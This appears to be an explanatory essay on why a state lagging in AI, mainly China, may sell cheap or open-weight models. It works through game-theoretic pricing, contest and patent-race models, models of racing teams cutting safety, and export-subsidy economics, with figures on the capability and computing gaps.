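# Why a state behind in the AI race may compete with cheap or subsidised models, and how this affects the spread of AI

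## The states, the gap between them and the ways to supply a model

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most capable models (the trained programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind and compete largely on price. They tend to charge less for access than the American leaders, and they often publish their models for anyone to download.

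The Chinese and US governments both treat AI as strategic. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that China had a comprehensive plan for AI by 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. In the United States, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition, according to NIST, its parent agency. Governments usually guard technology they consider strategic, such as the designs of fighter engines. Why, then, would anyone underprice an AI model or give it away, and why would a government that is behind in the race tolerate this or even pay for it?

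The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable models, and a lagging state is a rival whose developers are behind. A frontier model is among the most capable available at the time. Training is the large computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A subsidy is public money, cheap credit, or discounted computing or power that lowers a supplier's or buyer's costs.

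Diffusion is the spread of AI use among countries, firms and people. A user is locked in when switching to another supplier has become difficult or expensive. Lock-in is weaker if there is a substitute, which is another model good enough for the same task. Withholding is when a developer or government decides not to release a model, or limits who may use it. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who could misuse them. A single free download can add to both diffusion and proliferation.

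### A small pricing game

We can use game theory to state the puzzle exactly. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome, whether for money, influence or security. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own.

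Take two suppliers, a leader with the better model and a lagging one with a worse model, and 100 customers. (The numbers are invented.) Each supplier charges either 3 or 1 per customer, and serving a customer costs nothing. Sixty customers do work that needs the better model, and they buy it at either price. The other forty find both models good enough, so they buy the cheaper one, or the better one if the prices are equal. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

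| | Lagging supplier charges 3 | Lagging supplier charges 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader charges 3** | 300, 0 | 180, 40 |
| **Leader charges 1** | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

If the leader charges 3, the lagging supplier's best response is to charge 1, which earns it 40 instead of nothing. The leader's best response to that is to stay at 3. Cutting its price to 1 would win back forty customers but lose 2 on each of the sixty who would have paid 3 anyway, so it would earn 100 instead of 180. A better model at 3 and a worse one at 1 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in this game. The lagging supplier charges the low price out of self-interest, since it cannot sell anything at the high one.

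Much depends on how many customers need the best model. If thirty needed it instead of sixty, the leader would earn 90 by holding its price and 100 by matching the cut, so it would match, and the lagging supplier would again be left with nothing. The size of the capability gap therefore matters, because as it narrows, fewer tasks remain that only the leader's model can do.

### Three ways to supply a model

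A supplier chooses what the customer receives as well as the price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, sorts models into those available only through a programming interface, those with open weights under a restrictive licence, and those with open weights and no such restrictions. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

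With hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests through an app or programming interface. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max work this way. The developer pays to train the model and then pays for the chips and electricity used to answer each request. It recovers the money through subscriptions or usage fees, or absorbs the loss. It can also raise the price later or cut a customer off.

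With open weights, the developer still pays for training, but whoever runs the model pays for inference, whether that is the user or a hosting company that charges the user. Under a restrictive licence, the developer can still earn money from others' use of the model, for instance by reserving certain commercial uses and selling permission for them. Under a permissive licence, a rival can host the model for profit without paying the developer. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted, and DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted. As OpenAI's model shows, companies in the leading state give models away too.

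This division of costs matters a good deal to a supplier that is short of chips. Underpriced hosted access costs the supplier more with every request, because each answer uses its own hardware. An extra download costs the developer almost nothing, and the model runs on other people's hardware. Users still have to pay for the computing power to run a free model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of eighteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Many users of an open model of that size will therefore pay a host to run it.

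Developers also mix these methods. Moonshot offered K3 first and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July, with a technical report and some of its training software. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes the licence as a modified version of the short, very permissive MIT licence. Any restrictions would be in the modifications, so an announcement that calls a model "open" does little to establish who may earn money from it.

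### How far behind China is

K3 also challenged the usual estimates of the gap. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released it on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It immediately entered the top tier of the rankings run by Arena, a service on which people compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). In the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports these results.

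A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) made the headline look premature. The British and American government testing bodies had tried K3 on hacking tasks and found it well below the best US models. In one test, models had to turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the leading models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

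Arena's ranking and the hacking tests can both be right, because Arena voters judge a single answer or web page on sight, while a network attack is a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. The testers call their results preliminary and ran only a selection of tests, but 0 out of 41 against 20 is hard to explain by chance.

The gap is often measured as the number of months between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese model reaching it. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and found an average lag of only four months since January 2026. Some of the difference may come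 from the choice of tests. CAISI included two benchmarks with unpublished questions, and a model cannot do well on those by having seen the answers in training.

The newest figures are also mixed. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took no more than 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary US model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Yet in early December it still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages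 are the least informative figures, because a 3% gap in score could mean almost nothing on an easy test or could cover exactly the tasks that customers pay most for.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) raises a further problem with counting months. A lag of seven months behind a leader that keeps moving does not show how fast the follower would advance alone. Part of China's capability comes from domestic chips, data and talent, but part comes from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

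Recent reporting suggests the American contribution to Chinese AI models is significant. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because US companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, which a US rule of 19 November restricts.

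The gap in computing capacity is much greater. According to a November 2026 comparison reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives Horinger's capacity as about 81,000 H100-equivalents (one being the capacity of a single H100 chip), so Colossus 2 must have more than a million.

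Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Any figure for China is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled in through 2025. China's own production will not close the gap soon, since Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Individual Chinese companies are short of computing too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

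China's best models are a few months behind those of the United States, and China has perhaps a seventh of the American computing capacity. This smaller capacity limits supply as much as quality, because the chips that train the next model could often be used to run models for foreign customers instead.

China leads the United States on electricity. It has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, from the blog Tech Trenches, reports that China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage. The post acknowledges that the two categories differ, and a gigawatt of solar panels yields far less electricity than a gigawatt of steady supply. Still, ample power partly makes up for weaker chips, because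 an operator can run more of them. Epoch AI expects this at Horinger, where power use should roughly double by early 2028 while computing capacity grows by about three quarters. China is also the world's largest manufacturer, which would matter more in a contest over robots and factory automation than in a ranking of chatbots. Whether a state is "lagging" therefore depends on the contest, and China is lagging in the one over frontier models.

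### Companies and their governments

Chinese developers seem to decide individually whether to give their models away. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. Baidu kept its models closed for years before it began to release the weights of some of its flagships. This pattern might come from companies looking for a business model, but it would hardly come from a single national instruction.

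Chinese AI companies also have investors to satisfy. According to CAISI's (2026) evaluation of GLM-5.2, Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by mid-July, though its 2025 revenue was just $105 million. Shareholders who pay that much expect growth, and offering a cheap or free model is a common way to gain users before making a profit. Chinese AI companies also earn money from related businesses such as cloud computing and advertising, so a developer with a cloud business can gain from a model it gives away.

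Stanford HAI's brief concludes that government support has played a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models, though it is not the only cause, and that there is no guarantee it will last. Two days after K3 came out, Beijing's city government was promoting it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). This is evidence that the city government approved of the release, but not that anyone in government ordered it or paid for it.

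In the pricing game, suppose that serving a customer costs the lagging supplier 1.2 instead of nothing. At a price of 1 it loses 8 on its forty customers, so a company that cares only about this year's profit stays out of the market. A company may still charge 1 if its investors expect those customers to pay more later, or if a government covers the loss with a subsidy. A government may do this if having forty foreign customers rely on its country's model is worth more than 8 to it.

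## How being behind changes a state's effort and appetite for risk

In the pricing game, the gap between the two models was fixed, but a lagging state also has to decide how hard to try to close it. It has three broad options. It can try less hard because its odds of catching up no longer justify the effort. It can gamble, for instance by pursuing a line of research that will probably fail or by releasing a model without safety testing. Or it can compete for something else, such as foreign users who do not need the best model.

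Economists have studied for decades how being behind can lead competitors to give up or take bigger risks, mostly in patent races between companies. Many of their results depend on the race having a single prize, which is doubtful for AI.

### Easing off

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The leader exerts effort x at a cost of a per unit. The laggard exerts y at a cost of b per unit. Their expected payoffs are:

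- Leader: Vx/(x + y) − ax
- Laggard: Vy/(x + y) − by

Each side adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. That happens when Vy/(x + y)² = a for the leader and Vx/(x + y)² = b for the laggard. Dividing the laggard's equation by the leader's gives x/y = b/a, so a side whose effort costs twice as much per unit exerts half as much of it as its rival.

If each side's cost per unit of effort is 1, each exerts V/4, where V is the prize. If the laggard's cost is 2, perhaps because it has to use worse chips, the leader exerts 2V/9 and the laggard V/9. With a prize of 900, each side exerts 225 in the even contest, while in the uneven one the leader exerts 200 and the laggard 100. The laggard then wins one time in three, and its expected profit falls from 225 to 100, while the leader's rises from 225 to 400.

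The leader also reduces its effort, even though its own costs have not changed, because extra effort gains it less against a weaker rival. If AI competition worked this way, export controls that made research more expensive in China would also slow research in the United States.

The laggard never quits in this contest, since even a little effort gives it some chance of winning. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that a laggard may quit when progress accumulates. In the paper's basic model, two firms pursue a patent worth V, and research costs c per unit of time. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment, μ, rises with its experience, so its expected profit rate, μV − c, is negative at first and positive later. The race is profitable for a single firm, but not for two firms that both stay in until the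 end.

Under these conditions, the firm that starts first ends up with no rival, however small its head start. This is called ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small amount. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience that continuing is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it would never quit. The follower would then lose money by staying. It can foresee this from the beginning, so it drops out immediately. Its chance of making the discovery may be almost as good as the leader's, but it has no way of becoming the more likely winner.

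The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, so that a firm with less experience can get lucky, finish the preliminary stage first and become the favourite. For some costs and odds, the follower then stays in the race for a while or even to the end. A follower can also leapfrog if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader responds. Both conditions seem to hold in AI, where research has many stages and companies keep their unreleased models secret.

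A government can also prevent preemption by covering its company's losses. The follower quits only because a race in which neither firm gives up would lose money, and the subsidy removes that reason.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players racing for an indivisible prize. In their model, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty about progress and finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage patent race.

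Research on companies provides some evidence for this. In 2005, Aghion and colleagues found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition in an industry gets tougher. They argue that firms level with each other innovate to escape tough competition, while a firm far behind has less reason to try because it expects competition to reduce the profit from catching up.

These results could predict either effort or discouragement in China, depending on how one measures the gap. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, which makes the race look close. But Chinese developers have perhaps a seventh of the computing capacity, so each step takes a larger share of their resources, as it does for the laggard in the contest above. The contest models represent both differences as a single gap.

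### Gambling

Being behind can make a risk worth taking even when it yields less progress on average. Suppose a race has one round left, the follower is one step behind, and ordinary work moves each side forward one step. If the follower sticks to ordinary work, it is certain to lose. If it instead tries a long shot that has a 20% chance of moving it three steps and otherwise moves it none, it advances only 0.6 of a step on average but has a 20% chance of winning.

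*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), named after the desperate long throw in American football, models this behaviour as a race between two players. Each can work safely and make steady progress, or take a risky course with a different average speed and a lot of random variation. Either can quit at any time. In equilibrium, the follower takes the risky course while it stays in the race, however slow that course is on average, and drops out if the gap becomes too large. The leader plays safe if the risky course is slower on average. If the risky course is somewhat faster, the leader also takes it when the follower is close to quitting, to push the follower out.

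With a larger prize, the follower stays in the race even when it is further behind. It gambles whenever it is behind, so a larger prize also raises the stakes of its gambles. Liu's basic model relies on the assumption that only the player in front can win at any given moment. A follower that stays just behind gets nothing, so it has little to lose from a gamble that fails. Liu later relaxes this assumption by giving the follower a chance to win and the loser a prize.

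A failed gamble on an unusual research programme mainly hurts whoever tried it, but skipping safety work on a dangerous system may harm others if the gamble fails.

### Cutting corners on safety

The best-known model of how being behind affects risk-taking is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

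Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and it can then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not provoke this:

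s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e

If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the risk rises to 75%, and in an exact tie disaster is certain. The smallest gap is the most dangerous here because the team with the highest score always wins. When two teams are almost level, the slightest cut in safety decides the race.

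The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When both capabilities are known, any close race is dangerous, including one between two strong teams.

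In reality the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model by making state i's chance of beating state j

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level, e is the mathematical constant 2.718 (not enmity), and m is the decisiveness of the race. With m = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. With m = 10, it gives 88%. If the race is not decisive, cutting corners gains a state little, and it has less reason to do so.

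Which gap is most dangerous now depends on what the states know. If capabilities are public, it is still a small gap. If each state knows only its own capability, a state that is weak cuts corners whether its rival is close or far ahead, because it cannot tell. Public knowledge is the more dangerous of the two only in decisive races (above m = 6 in one of their numerical examples). In less decisive races it is safer, since a state that knows it is far behind can stop trying to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

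| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret capabilities** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Public capabilities** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States might have given up if the Soviet lead had been real and visible, but instead it built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 against the Soviet Union's 4. It took risks because it believed it was behind, although it was in fact ahead. The four cases were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so they do not test the model.

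AI is a mixture of these situations. Anyone can test a released model, but rivals can only guess how good a company's unreleased models are. The losing side's product can also be dangerous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the risk of disaster, both sides invested less in safety, because each got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets states wait until the technology is safer, whereas states in the models above choose only once. A state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology is completely safe. Before level 3, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, which causes a disaster with probability δ₀. From level 2, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which has a lower probability of disaster,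 δ₁. A state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −e/2. Deploying the weaker version ends the race, by victory or disaster, with probability q. It spares the state the expected loss of e/2 with probability q but brings a loss of 1 with probability δ₁, so it is worthwhile only if qe is greater than 2δ₁. If qe is lower, both states can wait for the safe version, and there is no risk.

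If qe is somewhat higher, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, as Armstrong and colleagues found, because a laggard at level 1 deploys nothing until it has caught up. Above a second threshold, the gap becomes more dangerous than the tie. The laggard now deploys its crude version immediately, with the higher disaster probability δ₀, whereas if it were level with the leader it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may also take more risk to finish first. Stafford and colleagues call this the problem of "capable but frustrated laggards". It arises when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. They find it in a wide range of their calculations, though not for every combination of risks.

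This reverses Armstrong's result because of the assumptions that a laggard can win outright with inferior technology and that catching up makes the same performance safer. Both are plausible for some weapons. For example, a crude but working cyberweapon can do serious damage. It is harder to say what "winning outright" would mean for a commercial chatbot.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the chance of this rose the more often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five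 rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The experiment's preregistered predictions failed. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis and is fragile. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis ignored first-round choices. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the effect of being ahead disappeared or reversed. The more robust finding is that participants copied each other. A rival's Unsafe choice raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by more than 80%. The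 experiment therefore gives better evidence that players copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them take risks. Its setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the theoretical models hurts everyone.

### One race or several

Nearly all these models have one finish line and one winner, and many have just two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes a symmetric race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work, and describes this assumption as standard. The results might change if the loser could keep part of the prize.

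The formula for the contest at the start of this section gives the laggard one third, which can mean either a one-in-three chance of the whole prize or a certain third of the market. The expected profit is the same in both cases, so each side's effort is too. But the laggard's appetite for risk depends on whether the winner takes everything or the two sides split the market. Suppose the laggard could swap its steady 100 units of effort for a gamble with a 40% chance of yielding 250 units and a 60% chance of yielding nothing, while the leader stays at 200. If the side with more units takes everything, the gamble raises the laggard's chance of winning from zero to 40%. If the two split the market in proportion to their effort, the laggard has a share to lose, and the gamble reduces its expected share from 33% to 22%.

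A state that is far behind may not be discouraged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of their rivalry. No level of capability wins the race in this formula, and one more unit is worth the same to a state whether it is behind, level or ahead. A state also gains ψ from each unit by which it holds back its rival, which could give it a reason to sell its models at a loss if this deprives the leader of revenue it would have spent on research.

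*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn continuous profits, which rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of society's safety knowledge. In one type of equilibrium, the leader races to a certain point and then pauses, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The follower has no reason to hold back, because its progress adds nothing to the danger until it takes the lead. It is never discouraged, partly because development costs nothing in the model, but development is costly for a laggard short of chips.

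The size of the prize for coming first also affects the leader. In a model of states choosing between racing and pausing, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found that racing becomes less attractive as the winner's advantage shrinks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the racing among three AI companies comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and how much from each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, the companies go from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be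 removed. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their computing power on research, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

If there are several prizes, a laggard can choose where to compete. In the contest for the best model, where the prize is 900, the laggard's effort costs twice as much as the leader's and its expected profit is 100. Suppose there is also a prize for supplying users who want something cheap and good enough, and both sides' effort costs 1 there. Each side's expected profit is then a quarter of the prize, so a prize of 400 is also worth 100 to the laggard. If the laggard does not have enough chips and engineers for both contests, it will prefer the one for cheap models whenever that prize is worth more than 400. The leader has much less reason to switch, because the contest for the best model is worth 400 to it. It could therefore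 be sensible for the leader to concentrate on the frontier and the laggard on price.

This seems to fit the behaviour of Chinese developers better than a patent race does. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The participants blamed export controls and a shortage of computing power. In the strictest patent-race models, followers with such prospects drop out, but Alibaba and Z.ai kept releasing models. Moonshot, whose chief executive was also listed as a speaker (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026), released Kimi K3 six months later.

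Their persistence has other explanations. A 20% chance of overtaking still leaves some hope of leapfrogging the leader, and in some of the models that hope is enough to keep a follower competing. Executives who want more chips also have a reason to sound pessimistic about their chances without them. But the simplest explanation is probably that companies can profit from cloud services, subscriptions and customised models without being first.

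In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, argues that AI has no finish line. Graylin distinguishes four kinds of competition: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race that depends on how many people build on a product. In this account, the United States concentrates on the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. The essay is an opinion piece, and Graylin estimates that Chinese models are two to three months behind, whereas CAISI found a gap of eight months for DeepSeek's V4. The argument that rivals copy leads is more convincing, because the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years and an AI model is easier to copy than a bomb.

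The main argument against Graylin's view is that a finish line could appear later. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a constant lag in months can become a much larger lag in capability. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about three. A rival on the same path but seven months behind, the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index, would be less than halfway through when the leader finished. If the leader could then use its advantage to keep others from catching up, the laggard's foreign customers would be worth little. A lagging state that invests in market share is therefore betting that this will not happen, or will happen only after it has benefited from those customers.

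The Chinese government is also competing for influence. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi presented a new international AI organisation, WAICO, that focuses on infrastructure and skills in developing countries. It has its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Xi also promoted open-source AI as a public good. Joining WAICO requires little of a government and does not oblige it to use Chinese models, so the membership list is weak evidence of influence. But the initiative does show that Beijing is seeking influence it can gain without having the best model.

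## How a subsidy can win market share for the state that is behind

Subsidising exports can bring a lagging state influence through foreign users, and may also make it richer. In 1985, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government can sometimes raise its country's income by paying a company to export more, even after subtracting the cost of the subsidy. Their result is central to strategic trade theory, which deals with markets that have only a few large sellers. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander, 1995) explains that each seller's profit in such a market depends directly on what its rivals do. A government can therefore help its own company by getting rivals to compete less aggressively.

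### Getting the leader to cut back

Suppose a leading and a lagging supplier sell AI services to third countries, and one unit of service completes one task. A unit costs the leader 10 and the laggard 30, because the laggard's weaker model takes more attempts, and so more computing, to complete a task. The suppliers choose their quantities at the same time (Cournot competition), and the price is then 100 minus the total quantity.

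If the laggard supplies y units, the leader earns most by supplying (90 − y)/2. If the leader supplies x, the laggard earns most by supplying (70 − x)/2. Both conditions hold when the leader supplies 36.7 units and the laggard 16.7.

Now let the laggard's government pay its company s for each unit. The laggard's quantity becomes (50 + 2s)/3 and the leader's (110 − s)/3, so each extra 1 of subsidy raises the laggard's sales by two thirds of a unit and lowers the leader's by one third. The lagging country's net gain is the company's profit minus the subsidy, or (50 − s)(50 + 2s)/9. This is highest when s is 12.5:

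| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 12.5 for the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 46.7 | 42.5 |
| Leader's quantity | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| Laggard's quantity | 16.7 | 25 |
| Leader's profit | 1,344 | 1,056 |
| Laggard's profit, net of subsidy | 278 | 312.5 |

The subsidy raises the laggard's market share from 31% to 43%. Its government spends 312.5, but the company's profit rises by 347, so the country gains about 35.

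The laggard could have supplied 25 units without a subsidy, but the leader would not have believed a promise to do so, because if the leader cut back to 32.5 units, an unsubsidised laggard would earn most by supplying only 18.75. The subsidy makes 25 units the laggard's most profitable choice, so the leader expects it to supply that much and cuts back.

The leader also has to believe the government will keep paying. If the government cancelled the subsidy after the leader had cut back but before the subsidised company had chosen a quantity, the country would earn 352 instead of 312.5. A leader that expected the cancellation would not cut back. The order of decisions can also work against the government. Brander describes a model by Carmichael in which exporters set their prices first, as aircraft makers such as Boeing reportedly did before the US Export-Import Bank decided on its support.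 The exporter then charges more because it knows the government will make up the difference to the buyer.

In the example, the leader loses 288, over eight times what the lagging country gains. Most of the difference goes to buyers through the lower price. A subsidy therefore earns the lagging country little, but it is quite an efficient way to hurt a rival. Suppose the lagging state wants to deprive the leader of money for research, and values each unit of profit the leader loses at half a unit of its own. It would then choose a subsidy of 32, which cuts the leader's profit to 676 and the lagging country's net profit to 228.

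### When the leader subsidises too

The leader's government can do the same, and it has more to gain. If only one government subsidises, its best subsidy in this example is 25, minus half its own company's unit cost, plus a quarter of the rival's. That is 12.5 for the laggard and 27.5 for the leader. A subsidy earns more when the company receiving it makes more on each extra sale, so companies that need help are the least attractive to subsidise, as Brander points out.

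If both governments subsidise, each has to take the other's subsidy into account. The leader's government then pays 26 per unit and the laggard's pays 6. The table gives each country's profit net of subsidy, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard's government does not subsidise | Laggard's government subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's government does not subsidise** | 1,344, 278 | 1,056, 312.5 |
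| **Leader's government subsidises** | 1,512.5, 56 | 1,352, 72 |

Each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, so both subsidise. The price falls to 36. Compared with no subsidies, the laggard's net profit drops from 278 to 72 and its market share from 31% to 19%. If it alone stopped subsidising, it would earn only 56.

The leading country earns slightly more with subsidies, 1,352 instead of 1,344. This gain would become a small loss if the leader's unit cost were 11 instead of 10. If both companies had a cost of 10, the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, earning 648 each with subsidies instead of 900 without.

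These numbers come from formulas in *Export Subsidy Competition and the WTO Agreement* (Wang, 2003). Wang shows that an exporter with low enough costs gains from a subsidy war while its high-cost rival loses, and that buyers do best when both governments subsidise. In the example, the buyers' surplus (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) rises from 1,422 without subsidies to 1,653 if only the laggard's government subsidises and 2,048 if both do. In a subsidy war, the buyers gain more than the two exporting countries together lose, so the three groups are better off overall.

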